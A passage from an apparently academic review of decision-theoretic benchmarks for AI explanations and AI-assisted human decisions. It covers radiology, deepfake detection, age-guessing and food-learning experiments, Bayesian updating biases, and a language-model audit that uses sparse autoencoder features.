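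*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) also uses Shapley values to divide the payoff from a decision, but without people's guesses. It applies them to programs that make a prediction and then choose the best action for it. A feature that changes the prediction a lot gets a score of zero if the best action stays the same. The method explicitly measures value relative to the decision that the average prediction would lead to. ILIV-SHAP is meant to measure value relative to what people already know, and to do that it would have to start from the guesses they make before seeing any prediction.

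## Benchmarks computed from medical records, deepfake judgments and simulated users

For the house-price experiment, the researchers recruited participants and built the AI models themselves. They have also calculated benchmarks from data others had collected, such as hospital records and people's judgments of deepfake videos, and from the answers of a language model that stood in for people.

Such calculations can show how much useful information a signal contains and how much of it is missing from people's answers, but not how an explanation would affect their decisions, because nobody randomly assigned people to decide with or without one. People may still ignore the information after an explanation points it out. Their decisions may also improve by more than the information's calculated value, as in the house-price experiment, where the AI's predictions seem to have helped people correct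 the scale of their guesses.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' reports

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* includes an analysis of X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The state is whether the patient had cardiac dysfunction, which the researchers determined from two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, using cutoffs that depend on age. The tests do not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, so both radiologists and AI models can be judged against them.

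The researchers trained five image models to predict the state from 12,228 X-rays and kept 12,229 others for the analysis. The models were moderately accurate. Inception v3, for example, gave a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to one without it about 76% of the time. To represent the radiologists' judgments, the researchers ran a program over the written reports that labels a finding as positive, negative or uncertain. The payoff was the quadratic score, under which someone who always says 50% earns 0.75. (The researchers describe 0.75 as the score for random guessing, but someone who says 0% or 100% on the toss of a coin earns only 0.50.)

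Every model supplied at least 20% of the total information value that the reports had left unexploited, and the reports also added information to every model. The researchers see the first result as a reason to give radiologists AI help, and the second as a reason to look for information that the models' training data lack.

The second result could arise even if radiologists knew nothing beyond the X-ray. For example, if an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, the model might pick up only the enlarged heart while the radiologist mentions only the fluid. Each then adds information the other lacks, although both signs are in the image. A radiologist may also know why a doctor ordered the X-ray, which the model does not, but the analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

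The first result may overstate what radiologists miss. The models learned from thousands of blood-test results, while the radiologists were describing an image for another doctor. The program then reduced each description to one of three labels, and so to three levels of risk, while a model can give any probability. Anything the radiologist wrote down but the program discarded therefore counts as information the radiologist lacked.

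The percentages also depend on what "total" means. According to the appendix, it is the value of the report label and the five predictions together, although a caption in the main text says it includes the X-rays themselves. If the appendix is right, the total leaves out anything in the X-rays that all six signals missed, but the researchers can estimate it fairly well because each patient contributes a label and five numbers instead of an image.

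Vision Transformer added slightly more to the reports than the other models, and Inception v3 slightly less. This order held at every threshold the researchers checked, so Vision Transformer would be the best choice whatever the payoff. That is useful to a hospital that has to pick a model before its doctors agree on how much weight to give a missed diagnosis. The ranking does not measure how much the hospital's radiologists would improve with that model.

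### A biopsy decision that no doctor made

Guo and colleagues use records from the same hospital to illustrate their biopsy example, with a score of 0.5 for withholding the biopsy. The "disease" is again cardiac dysfunction, determined by the blood tests. A doctor would have little reason to order a biopsy to learn what a blood test has already shown, so the numbers illustrate the method but have little bearing on real biopsies.

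The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. The baseline must therefore be close to 0.5, the score for never ordering a biopsy, and the ceiling close to 0.62. An ideal decision-maker gains only from patients whose chance of disease is above 50%, and the gain from each is the excess over 50%. For example, if 30% of patients had a 90% chance of disease and nobody else exceeded 50%, the gain would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

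Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict the disease from the X-ray and generated four kinds of explanation: a LIME heatmap, a SHAP heatmap, the most similar X-ray with the same predicted label, and the most similar one with a different label. Each had much less value on its own than the full case, so someone who saw only the explanation would perform well below the ceiling.

The two kinds of example had more value on their own than LIME and SHAP. This may be because a similar X-ray shows roughly what the patient's own X-ray looks like, while a heatmap shows only where the model found its evidence. However, a hospital can't tell from this ranking which explanation to show doctors who already have the patient's X-ray.

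The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. Guo and colleagues calculate it here as $R_X-R_H$, and the theoretic value is $R_X-R_\varnothing$. If the two are equal, then

$$R_H\approx R_\varnothing,$$

so the "human" decisions were worth almost nothing to an ideal decision-maker. Allowing for rounding, they improved on the baseline by at most about 0.01.

This is an implausible description of physicians, and no physician made these decisions. Guo and colleagues generated them by applying rules to eight labels extracted from the radiology reports, such as edema and an enlarged heart. The rules may have discarded most of what the radiologists knew, or the payoff may have made the remaining information useless.

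The payoff could make informative recommendations useless on their own. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease and the rules recommend a biopsy for 40% of patients. Of these, 45% have the disease, compared with 20% of the others. The chance of disease is below 50% either way, so an ideal decision-maker who saw only the recommendations would never order a biopsy and would score 0.5. Adding an explanation could raise the estimated chance above 50% for some patients. This would fit another of Guo and colleagues' results, that the decisions raised the ceiling when combined with an explanation.

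The near-equality means that the decisions contained almost nothing for the human-complementary value to remove, so the example doesn't test that measure. An X-ray would probably add less to the decisions of real physicians, who can also examine the patient and ask about symptoms.

### What people miss in deepfake videos

The deepfake analysis uses judgments from real people, which Matthew Groh and colleagues collected for *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). Participants watched a video and said how likely it was to be a deepfake, from 0% to 100%. They then saw an AI detector's estimate and could change their answer.

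*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gives the number of participants as 5,524, but this is probably the size of a different experiment. Groh and colleagues report two studies with 15,016 participants in total. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a study of how viewers' biases affect deepfake detection, gives 9,492 for the one in which people saw the AI's estimate, which leaves 5,524 for the other. According to the review *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023), participants in that other experiment saw a real and a fake version of the same video and had to pick the fake.

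In the reanalysis, the total information value is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from having the AI's estimate, the person's two answers, and seven video features that Groh and colleagues had labelled by hand. The table lists each signal's share of that total alongside the accuracy figures in *Diverse Misinformation*.

| | Accuracy | Share of total information value |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 66% | about 15% |
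| AI alone | 65% | about 65% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 73% | about 30% |

People and the AI were equally accurate on their own and more accurate together. But people's final answers had less than half the information value of the AI's estimate, which they could have copied. The researchers conclude that people are bad at telling when the AI is right.

The two columns are hard to reconcile. Half the videos were fake, so answers that are right 73% of the time are worth at least 0.053 points of quadratic score to an ideal decision-maker (the square of 0.23, their margin over guessing). If that is 30% of the total, the total is at least about 0.18, and the AI's estimates are worth at least 0.11. An ideal decision-maker using those estimates would be right more than 70% of the time, but the AI is right 65% of the time.

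This may have an innocent explanation. The 65% comes from a separate set of test videos, and the detector may have done better on the videos that participants watched. Its percentages may also have been badly calibrated in a way that an ideal decision-maker would know about but a participant would not. For instance, videos it rated 40% likely to be fake may usually have been fake.

Another possibility is overfitting. The AI gives every viewer of a video the same estimate, so an estimate unique to one video would identify it. People's answers to the same video vary, so they can't identify it this way. Until someone repeats the calculation on new videos, the 65% and the estimate of how much people wasted may both be too high.

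The hand-labelled features, which suggest what people miss, record whether a video is grainy, blurry or dark, and whether it shows a flickering face, two people, a floating distraction or a person with dark skin. Knowing that a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than it would have improved the AI's estimates. People may not have noticed the flicker, or they may have noticed it and blamed a poor recording. After they saw the AI's estimate, knowing about the flicker would have improved their answers slightly less, and the potential improvement from the other features hardly changed. The researchers think that people were relying on the AI's estimate without taking in the clues behind it.

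Skin colour showed the opposite pattern, adding more to the AI's estimates than to people's answers. The researchers infer that people already used information associated with it more than the AI did. They warn against drawing causal or demographic conclusions from the label, which is subjective. Another problem is that the ideal decision-maker exploits any pattern in the data. If fakes happened to be more common among videos of people with dark skin in this dataset, treating such videos as suspicious would improve someone's score on the benchmark but could make them less accurate elsewhere.

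An explanation that pointed out flickering faces might help, but *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of deepfake detection by online crowds, cites experiments by Somoray and Miller in which teaching people detection strategies led to small improvements at best. In the benchmark's terms, people had the information but still did not use it well.

Independent studies have found that people and detectors make different mistakes, but their results differ on which is better. In *Deepfake detection* (2020), two detectors struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot. In *Is this real?*, an algorithm beat people on still images, where people did no better than chance, but people beat an algorithm on videos. The shares in the table therefore apply to one detector and one set of videos. They also apply to people whom researchers had told to look for fakes, and in *Diverse Misinformation*,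 people without that warning were right only 51% of the time.

### Auditing a model with a simulated user

Explanations can also help researchers inspect an AI model itself. Hullman discusses a DeepMind proposal to judge interpretability methods by whether they directly solve problems on the path to artificial general intelligence. She argues that decision theory already has the tools to judge such methods. To demonstrate this, Guo and colleagues tested whether an explanation could reveal that a language model had learned from toxic comments.

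One experiment used two models, one trained on toxic online comments and the other on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, one of the two models, chosen at random, continued the text. The decision-maker saw the comment and the continuation and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The payoff was accuracy.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text, so a reader can often describe it in words. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions, and the explanations listed the one to five most important features. Qwen3-14B also made the decisions, with and without the explanations, in place of a human auditor.

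| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

For an ideal decision-maker, the value of the explanation rose until it listed three features and then levelled off. The gap to the ceiling was only about 4% of the theoretic value. Qwen gained at most four points, even with five features. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen left much of the available information unused, and suggest measures such as training.

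Proposition 1 does not apply to this task because the unknown state is which model produced the text. The two models could write the same continuation with different internal activity, so the explanation can give even an ideal decision-maker new information. Auditing is therefore a more promising use of explanations than most of the decision-support tasks above.

The ceiling is also hard to interpret because there were only two models, so the ideal decision-maker can learn any difference between them. If a feature about football happened to be active in only one model, its description would reveal the right answer, though it has nothing to do with toxicity and would not help anyone audit a third model. Qwen was not given these accidental differences and had to rely on what the descriptions meant. Some of the information it appears to have wasted may be of this kind. A fairer ceiling would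 use many pairs of models and score the ideal decision-maker on pairs it had not seen.

The comparison with and without explanations has another flaw. Only the instructions with features told Qwen that it was a "model security analyst" checking whether a model was harmful, so the gains could partly reflect this wording. The wording alone probably had little effect, however, because the instructions with a single feature brought no gain. The increase from one feature to five is better evidence that the features helped, since only the list of features changed.

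### What simulated users say about people

Qwen's four-point gain is weak evidence of how a human auditor would do. Qwen may find the descriptions easier to use because it wrote them, and it does not tire as a person would when reading feature lists. The narrow intervals do not account for differences between decision-makers, because only one was tested.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review when language models can replace human participants. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, the language models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. They tended to overestimate effect sizes.

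Such false positives are a particular concern for explanations, because most experiments with people have found that explanations add little to AI predictions. A simulated study could easily find a benefit that people would not get. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploratory work, such as choosing which designs to test on people, but argue that matching human results in one setting cannot guarantee that a model is free of systematic bias in another. By this standard the audit, which Hullman also co-authored, is exploratory, although its results appear under the heading of behavioral value.

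For stronger conclusions, they recommend statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to correct the simulated answers. In its simplest form, people and the language model both judge a small shared set of cases, and the model also judges a much larger set. Suppose explanations raise the model's accuracy by 4 points on the large set. On the shared set, they raise the model's accuracy by 5 points and people's accuracy by 1 point. The model overstates the gain by 4 points on the shared set, so the corrected estimate for people on the large set is 4 − 4 = 0 points. The correction is valid only if the shared cases are representative of the larger set, and it saves money only if the model's answers track people's closely.

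Qwen's answers need no such correction if the auditor will also be Qwen. Researchers who plan to have a language model inspect other models could treat the audit as a direct test of that system, but they would still need to try it on models other than the two in the experiment.

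## Experiments on how people update beliefs with AI advice

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, distinguish four sources of behavioral loss. People may start with a wrong idea of how common each state is (*prior loss*), fail to take in the signal (*receiver loss*), revise their beliefs incorrectly (*updating loss*), or choose badly given what they believe (*optimization loss*).

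### Four doctors with the same score

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and an AI flags 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. A doctor decides which patients to send for a further test, and loses 3 points for each missed case and 1 point for each needless test. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 25%. By Bayes' rule, the chance is 31% for a flagged patient and 3% for an unflagged patient, so the doctor does best by testing only flagged patients.

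The table compares an ideal doctor with four others, each of whom makes one kind of error.

| Doctor | Belief before the AI's output | Belief after a flag | Belief after no flag | Tests if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10% | 31% | 3% | 25% |
| Wrong prior | 2% | 8% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Overlooks the flag | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Updates too little | 10% | 18% | 5% | 25% |
| Chooses badly | 10% | 31% | 3% | 50% |

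Per 100 patients, the ideal doctor misses 2 cases, orders 18 needless tests and loses 24 points. The other four never order the test, so they each miss all 10 cases and lose 30 points. A researcher who recorded only their choices could not tell these four apart.

Asking the doctors for a probability after they see the AI's output would identify the one who overlooks the flag, because that doctor gives the same probability whether or not a patient is flagged. The other three give higher probabilities to flagged patients, so their calibrated score is as good as the ideal doctor's. To separate these three, the researcher also needs to know what they believed before seeing the AI's output and whether their choices fit their stated beliefs.

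Even then, the last doctor may have made no error. If nobody explained the payoff, the doctor may have assumed that all mistakes were equally bad, and under that assumption it is right not to test someone with a 31% chance of disease. Hullman and colleagues therefore warn that any test of one kind of loss also tests whether participants understood the task.

### What participants need to know

In the example, a flag means a 31% chance of disease because the disease is rare. If half the patients had it, the same flag would mean 80%. Someone who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time cannot tell which percentage applies. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can blame participants for a shortfall only if the participants had enough information to work out the best answer in principle. Participants must know the payoff and enough about how signals relate to states to form the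 right belief. Researchers can provide the information needed for that belief by stating how common each state is and how often the AI errs, by showing examples with known outcomes, or by displaying the probability of the state directly.

The paper checked whether 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, gave participants enough information. This condition applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven met it in every group and three more in some groups. Four did not report enough detail to judge, and the other 25 did not meet it. (The paper says that "at best" over 70% of the studies failed, but that counts the four unclear ones as failures. The other 25 alone are 64% of the 39.) Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same payoff to reward participants and to analyse their answers.

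Participants could rely on their own knowledge of, say, which flights are usually late, but Hullman and colleagues argue that the experiment would then also test whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researcher's dataset. They accept that a randomized experiment that doesn't meet the condition can still show that an AI raised accuracy.

### How researchers measure updating

To study updating, researchers ask for a probability before and after the advice. Call these $p$ and $p'$, and call the AI's recommendation $R$. They then fit a regression based on a rule that Grether proposed in 1980:

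$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha+\beta_2\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta_1\log\frac{\Pr(R\mid s=1)}{\Pr(R\mid s=0)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the person's final belief. The last term measures how strongly the recommendation favours state 1 over state 0. Bayes' rule is the case where $\alpha=0$ and both weights equal 1. *Conservatism* means giving the new evidence too little weight ($\beta_1<1$), and *base-rate neglect* means giving the earlier belief too little weight ($\beta_2<1$). A positive $\alpha$ means the person generally leans towards state 1.

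Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 80%. The AI from the earlier example then either flags the patient or does not. A flag is four times as likely if the disease is present, and no flag is four times as likely if it is absent.

| How the doctor updates | Belief if the AI agrees | Belief if the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 94% | 50% |
| Conservatism ($\beta_1=0.5$) | 89% | 67% |
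| Base-rate neglect ($\beta_2=0.5$) | 89% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 50% |

Conservatism and base-rate neglect produce the same answer when the AI agrees with a person, but push the answer in opposite directions when it disagrees. A doctor with both biases can ignore the AI's agreement yet respond to its disagreement exactly as Bayes' rule requires. To estimate how much weight people give their starting beliefs and the AI's advice, researchers therefore need many cases, with different starting beliefs and with advice that sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees.

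*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or given. A doctor who has estimated 80% may be reluctant to move away from it, which looks like conservatism in the regression. A doctor who sees the AI's estimate first may stay close to that instead, which leaves no independent first belief to use in the regression.

The table also assumes that the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated, which is doubtful when both look at the same X-ray. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and half the patients have the disease, but in half of all cases the AI picks up the same feature as the doctor and gives the same answer. After the doctor has read an X-ray as positive, the AI agrees 90% of the time if the disease is present and 60% of the time if it is absent. Its agreement should then raise the doctor's belief from 80% to 86%, rather than to the 94% that would be correct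 if their errors were unrelated. Its disagreement should still lower the belief to 50%. Overlooking this overlap is called *correlation neglect*, and it makes the doctor too confident when the AI agrees.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) fitted this kind of regression to radiologists' beliefs about pathologies in X-rays. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) summarises the results. The first version of the radiologist study compared twelve models of how people update. The best fit was the regression above, combined with the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The estimated weights showed that radiologists underreacted to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, which means giving the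 AI's information less weight than one's own ($\beta_1<\beta_2$). The opposite is *automation bias*.

The conservative doctor in the example makes both of these errors if the AI's mistakes overlap with the doctor's. When the AI agrees, the errors largely cancel, and the doctor says 89% where 86% is correct. When it disagrees, only the underreaction matters, and the doctor says 67% where 50% is correct. If radiologists behave like this, persuading them to give the AI full weight would correct their answers when it disagrees but make them more overconfident when it agrees, raising their answer from 89% to 94%. They would also need to learn that agreement from an AI that looked at the same image is weaker evidence than disagreement.

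The regression describes how radiologists' final beliefs relate to their first ones. Several mental processes could produce the same relationship, so a good fit does not establish that radiologists think this way.

### Guessing ages from photographs

Kovach and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a task that needed no training. They recruited 377 people in the United States through Prolific, and each judged 160 photographs of faces. Participants first stated the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. They then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their answer. The researchers picked one of each participant's 320 answers at random and scored it with a version of the quadratic rule, so a more accurate answer gave a better chance of a $6 bonus.

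The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, and their final answers in 66.2%. The AI did better than 91% of participants did with their final answers.

The regression gave $\beta_1=0.51$, $\beta_2=0.78$ and $\alpha=0.14$, which indicates conservatism, some base-rate neglect and automation neglect (because $\beta_1<\beta_2$). But these weights describe the answers poorly. The table shows what happened when the AI contradicted participants. The last column applies Bayes' rule to the AI's actual error rates, assuming its errors were unrelated to the participants'.

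| First belief that the person was over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change | Change by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | up 29 points | up 4 points at most |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | up 8 points | up about 24 points |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | down 8 points | down about 32 points |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | down 20 points | down 7 points at most |

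People who were unsure changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule implies, while people who were nearly certain changed theirs much more. No single weight on the AI's advice can produce both results. The regression with the estimated weights predicts that someone who starts at 2.5% will end at about 10%, but people in that group ended at 32% on average.

Participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged. The average change across all answers was 7 points towards the advice, so the answers that did change moved by about 33 points on average. Under the same assumption about errors, Bayes' rule never moves anyone by more than 25 points after "Over 21" or 33 points after "Under 21". Participants therefore usually ignored the AI's evidence completely, and otherwise moved about as far as Bayes' rule would ever take them, or further. The weight of 0.51 combines these two responses, so it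 doesn't mean that people typically took about half of the evidence into account.

A simpler rule predicted new answers better than the regression. Under this rule, people whose belief is already on the recommended side of 50% keep it, and everyone else moves part of the way to 50%. Kovach and colleagues estimated that people moved 56% of the way, which would take someone from 2.5% to 29%. People may have read "More likely Over 21" literally, as meaning the chance was at least 50%, and adjusted their belief only if it conflicted with that. The 50% cut-off is only approximate. On average, "Over 21" advice raised beliefs that started below 62%, and "Under 21" advice lowered beliefs that started above 31%.

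The large changes at the extremes may have been sensible, because many people were probably far too certain at first. About 14% of first answers were between 96% and 100%, yet more than a third of all first answers were wrong. Someone who said 2.5% when 20% was justified would be right to change their answer a lot when the AI disagreed. The Bayesian column can't show this because it uses people's first beliefs as stated.

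Half the participants read that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most people. With every recommendation, they also saw how often it was right for people over 21 and under 21. Yet they updated their beliefs in much the same way as the other participants. After the experiment, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% for the others. In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people who knew the model's accuracy did much better than those who saw only its prediction. Participants in that experiment did not have to give an answer before they saw the prediction, which may have made them more willing to follow it.

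Most of these results are not evidence of error under Hullman and colleagues' condition. Nobody told participants that half the people in the photographs were over 21. The uninformed half of participants also had no way to know how good the AI was, and Kovach and colleagues agree that Bayes' rule then gives no unique answer. Even the informed half did not know how much the AI's errors overlapped with their own. But they did know that it was right 76% of the time and better than most people, so it is reasonable to fault them for final answers that were, on average, about ten points less accurate than the AI's.

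### Judging defendants before or after the advice

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested anchoring directly in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, the re-arrest experiment discussed earlier. Online participants read a defendant's demographic details, current charge and criminal history. They either saw the AI's recommendation immediately or answered first and revised after seeing it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate.

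In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's recommendation lowered reliance loss and slightly raised discrimination loss. This is plausible, since people who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. But the evidence is weaker than the main text suggests. An appendix repeats the analysis with grouped signals and reports the opposite, that reliance loss was lower in the group that saw the recommendation immediately. This may be a slip, because the appendix also states that all the main conclusions held.

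The baseline, which is the better of the AI's score and people's unaided score, was also slightly higher for the group that saw the recommendation immediately. Both groups had the same AI, so their baselines should have been equal if the groups were comparable. The difference may come from the estimate of what the immediate-recommendation group would have answered alone. Each loss is a percentage of the distance between baseline and benchmark, so an error in the baseline also changes the losses.

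Participants gave a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer. After they saw the AI's advice, their probabilities scored higher than unaided probabilities, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same as unaided ones. Fogliato and colleagues found no fixed rule connecting a participant's probability to their yes-or-no answer. This pattern could be optimization loss, if people learned something from the AI but failed to act on it.

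But someone who always chose the best answer given their beliefs could show the same pattern. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of re-arrest, and the AI's advice moves a participant's estimate from 40% to 30%. The expected quadratic score rises from 0.80 to 0.83, but both estimates imply the same yes-or-no answer, "no". The quadratic score also favours probabilities over yes-or-no answers, as an earlier section explained. A fairer test would convert each stated probability into the answer it implies, "yes" above 50% and "no" below, and compare that answer's score with the score of the participant's actual answer. Any difference would then be optimization loss.

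### Three imperfect decision-makers

None of these experiments varied the explanation. In an appendix to their paper on the value of explanations, Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect decision-maker and ask when an explanation could help each. They assume that all three change strategy only when they have evidence for doing so.

The *misinformed* decision-maker cannot tell some types of case apart. In the earlier example, the chance of state 1 was 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% for types 1 to 4. Suppose the decision-maker recognises types 1 and 4 but cannot tell type 2 from type 3. They can only guess on those two, so they are right 70% of the time overall. Explanation A labels type 2 blue and type 3 red. If they know what the labels mean, they can tell the two types apart and are right 80% of the time.

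This is consistent with Proposition 1, because a program computed the label from details the misinformed person could not make out. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations help such people if the explanation's relation to the state is easier to learn than the case's. Feature highlights might meet this condition for a reader who knows which words are suspicious but overlooks them in a long review.

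The *misoptimizing* decision-maker has the right beliefs but chooses erratically. Guo and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. In a common form of the rule, if $U(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, the chance of choosing it is

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{U(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{U(a')/\tau}},$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more erratic choices. With $\tau=0.4$, this person picks the better guess 88% of the time for types 1 and 4 and 73% of the time for types 2 and 3. They are right about 70% of the time overall, although they know enough to reach 80%.

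An explanation can help by showing this person how likely the prediction is to be right. Guo and colleagues suggest that the person might then give the prediction a weight equal to its chance of being right and give their own choice the remaining weight. In the example, this raises overall accuracy from 70% to 74%. But it lowers accuracy on type 3 cases from 59% to 50%, because the person still follows the prediction 30% of the time when it is probably wrong. Someone who followed the prediction only when it was more likely right than wrong would reach 80%. People like this might therefore do better with a display that recommends when to overrule the model than with one that leaves them to weigh the probability themselves.

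The *uninformed* decision-maker does not know how cases or predictions relate to the state. Guo and colleagues concede Fok and Weld's point that this decision-maker needs direct information about the state.

Participants sometimes respond to explanations that give them no evidence. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlights led people to follow the model more often and raised their accuracy. So when an explanation helps, researchers can't infer that participants were misinformed or misoptimizing, because they may just have found it persuasive.

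### What a benchmark can identify without asking for beliefs

Researchers can compute the total loss from choices alone. If they also know or can estimate people's unaided answers, they can separate following the AI too often from following it on the wrong cases. Even then, they cannot identify any of the biases in this section. For example, the four doctors would all appear to follow the AI's flags too rarely, whether the cause was a wrong prior, poor eyesight, conservatism or a misunderstood payoff.

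| Error | What researchers need in order to detect it |
|---|---|
| Misread signal | Stated probabilities after the signal, with outcomes |
| Wrong prior | Stated probabilities before the signal, and how common each state is |
| Conservatism and base-rate neglect | Stated probabilities before and after the advice, and the AI's error rates |
| Anchoring | Groups who see the advice at different times |
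| Correlation neglect | All that conservatism requires, and how the AI's errors depend on the person's first belief |
| Wrong choice given the belief | A stated probability and a choice for the same case, under a known payoff |

Correlation neglect (treating the AI's advice as independent of one's own information when the two overlap) is the hardest bias to establish. A doctor whose confidence in a diagnosis rises from 80% to 86% when the AI agrees may be accounting for the overlap correctly, or may be treating the AI as independent and giving it too little weight. Kovach and colleagues found that once they dropped the assumption of independence, their Bayesian model could fit almost any pattern of updating, except for people who began at exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers could vary the overlap, for example by telling some radiologists, truthfully, that the AI had analysed a different scan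 of the same patient. Radiologists who understood the overlap would give the AI's agreement more weight when it had analysed a different scan.

Hospital records seldom contain stated probabilities. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned how reliable the AI was, which would reduce prior loss, or stopped giving their own reading too much weight. They may also have begun to check the AI's flags less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which doesn't show which explanation is right. The hospital could begin to tell them apart by asking radiologists for a probability before and after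 they see the AI's result on a small random sample of scans, and later establishing which patients had clots.

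## Purposes of explanation that a single-decision benchmark does not count

The benchmarks in the earlier sections score one decision at a time. They assume that the person who sees the explanation also makes the decision and receives the payoff, that the model does not change, and that thinking takes no time or effort. The ideal decision-maker also knows the joint distribution of signals and states from the start. Each assumption leaves out something people want from explanations.

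### Learning that improves later decisions

An explanation may teach someone a fact that improves their next decision even if it does not change the present one. A single-decision benchmark does not measure this benefit, because it scores only the present decision and because an ideal decision-maker who knows the joint distribution has nothing left to learn.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured this kind of learning with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Each fact came up in three questions: one to test what people already knew, one with help, and one to test what they had learned. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 60% to 70%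 right would score 0.25.

The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. Each of three experiments, with 221 to 268 people, used a different design.

| What the AI gave | Improvement with the help | Learning | Learning from "right or wrong" feedback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after the person had answered | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
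| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

People answered better with the AI's help in all three experiments, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than simple feedback did. A repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same result. Participants also learned a good deal (0.32 to 0.35) when they answered without the AI and then read an explanation along with their result, so the wording of the explanations was not the problem. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who have a recommendation can act on it without working through the explanation, whereas those who have only the explanation must work out which meal it supports.

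The designs are harder to compare with each other than with the feedback, because they come from separate experiments with different mixes of volunteers and paid workers. The AI never made a mistake, so the results do not show what people learn from a wrong explanation. The study took about six minutes, too short to show whether the learning lasts.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, found that people can learn even when they get a recommendation, if the explanation addresses their likely mistake. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious people with different goals, abilities and preferences. The usual explanations gave the reasons for the AI's choice. Contrastive explanations compared that choice with the wrong exercise a layperson would most likely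 pick, and covered only the differences between the two. For example, participants might read that running suits someone who wants to lose weight better than pilates does, because running is cardio. The researchers predicted the layperson's choice with a model fitted to other people's unaided answers.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI, which was right on 10 of them, and then five more alone. The figures adjust for how well people did on the first five.

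| What participants saw | Accuracy on the 14 questions | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | 32% |
| Usual explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

The contrastive explanation showed no advantage over the usual one on the 14 questions, but on the later questions, people who had seen the contrast with the predicted mistake were 8 points more accurate (p = 0.02). The reason for this gain is less clear, because a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise led to 41% accuracy afterwards, and the 6-point difference between the two contrasts was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The new skill did not help people reject bad advice during the experiment. They repeated the AI's wrong answers 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, although in those cases the contrast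 was between two wrong exercises.

The evidence is limited because eight points on a five-question test is less than half a question per person, and the test came immediately after the practice. The comparison with no AI is weaker than the comparison between explanations. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that the group without AI had only 87 people, against 125 to 146 in the others, and some rules for excluding careless participants applied only to people who had the AI.

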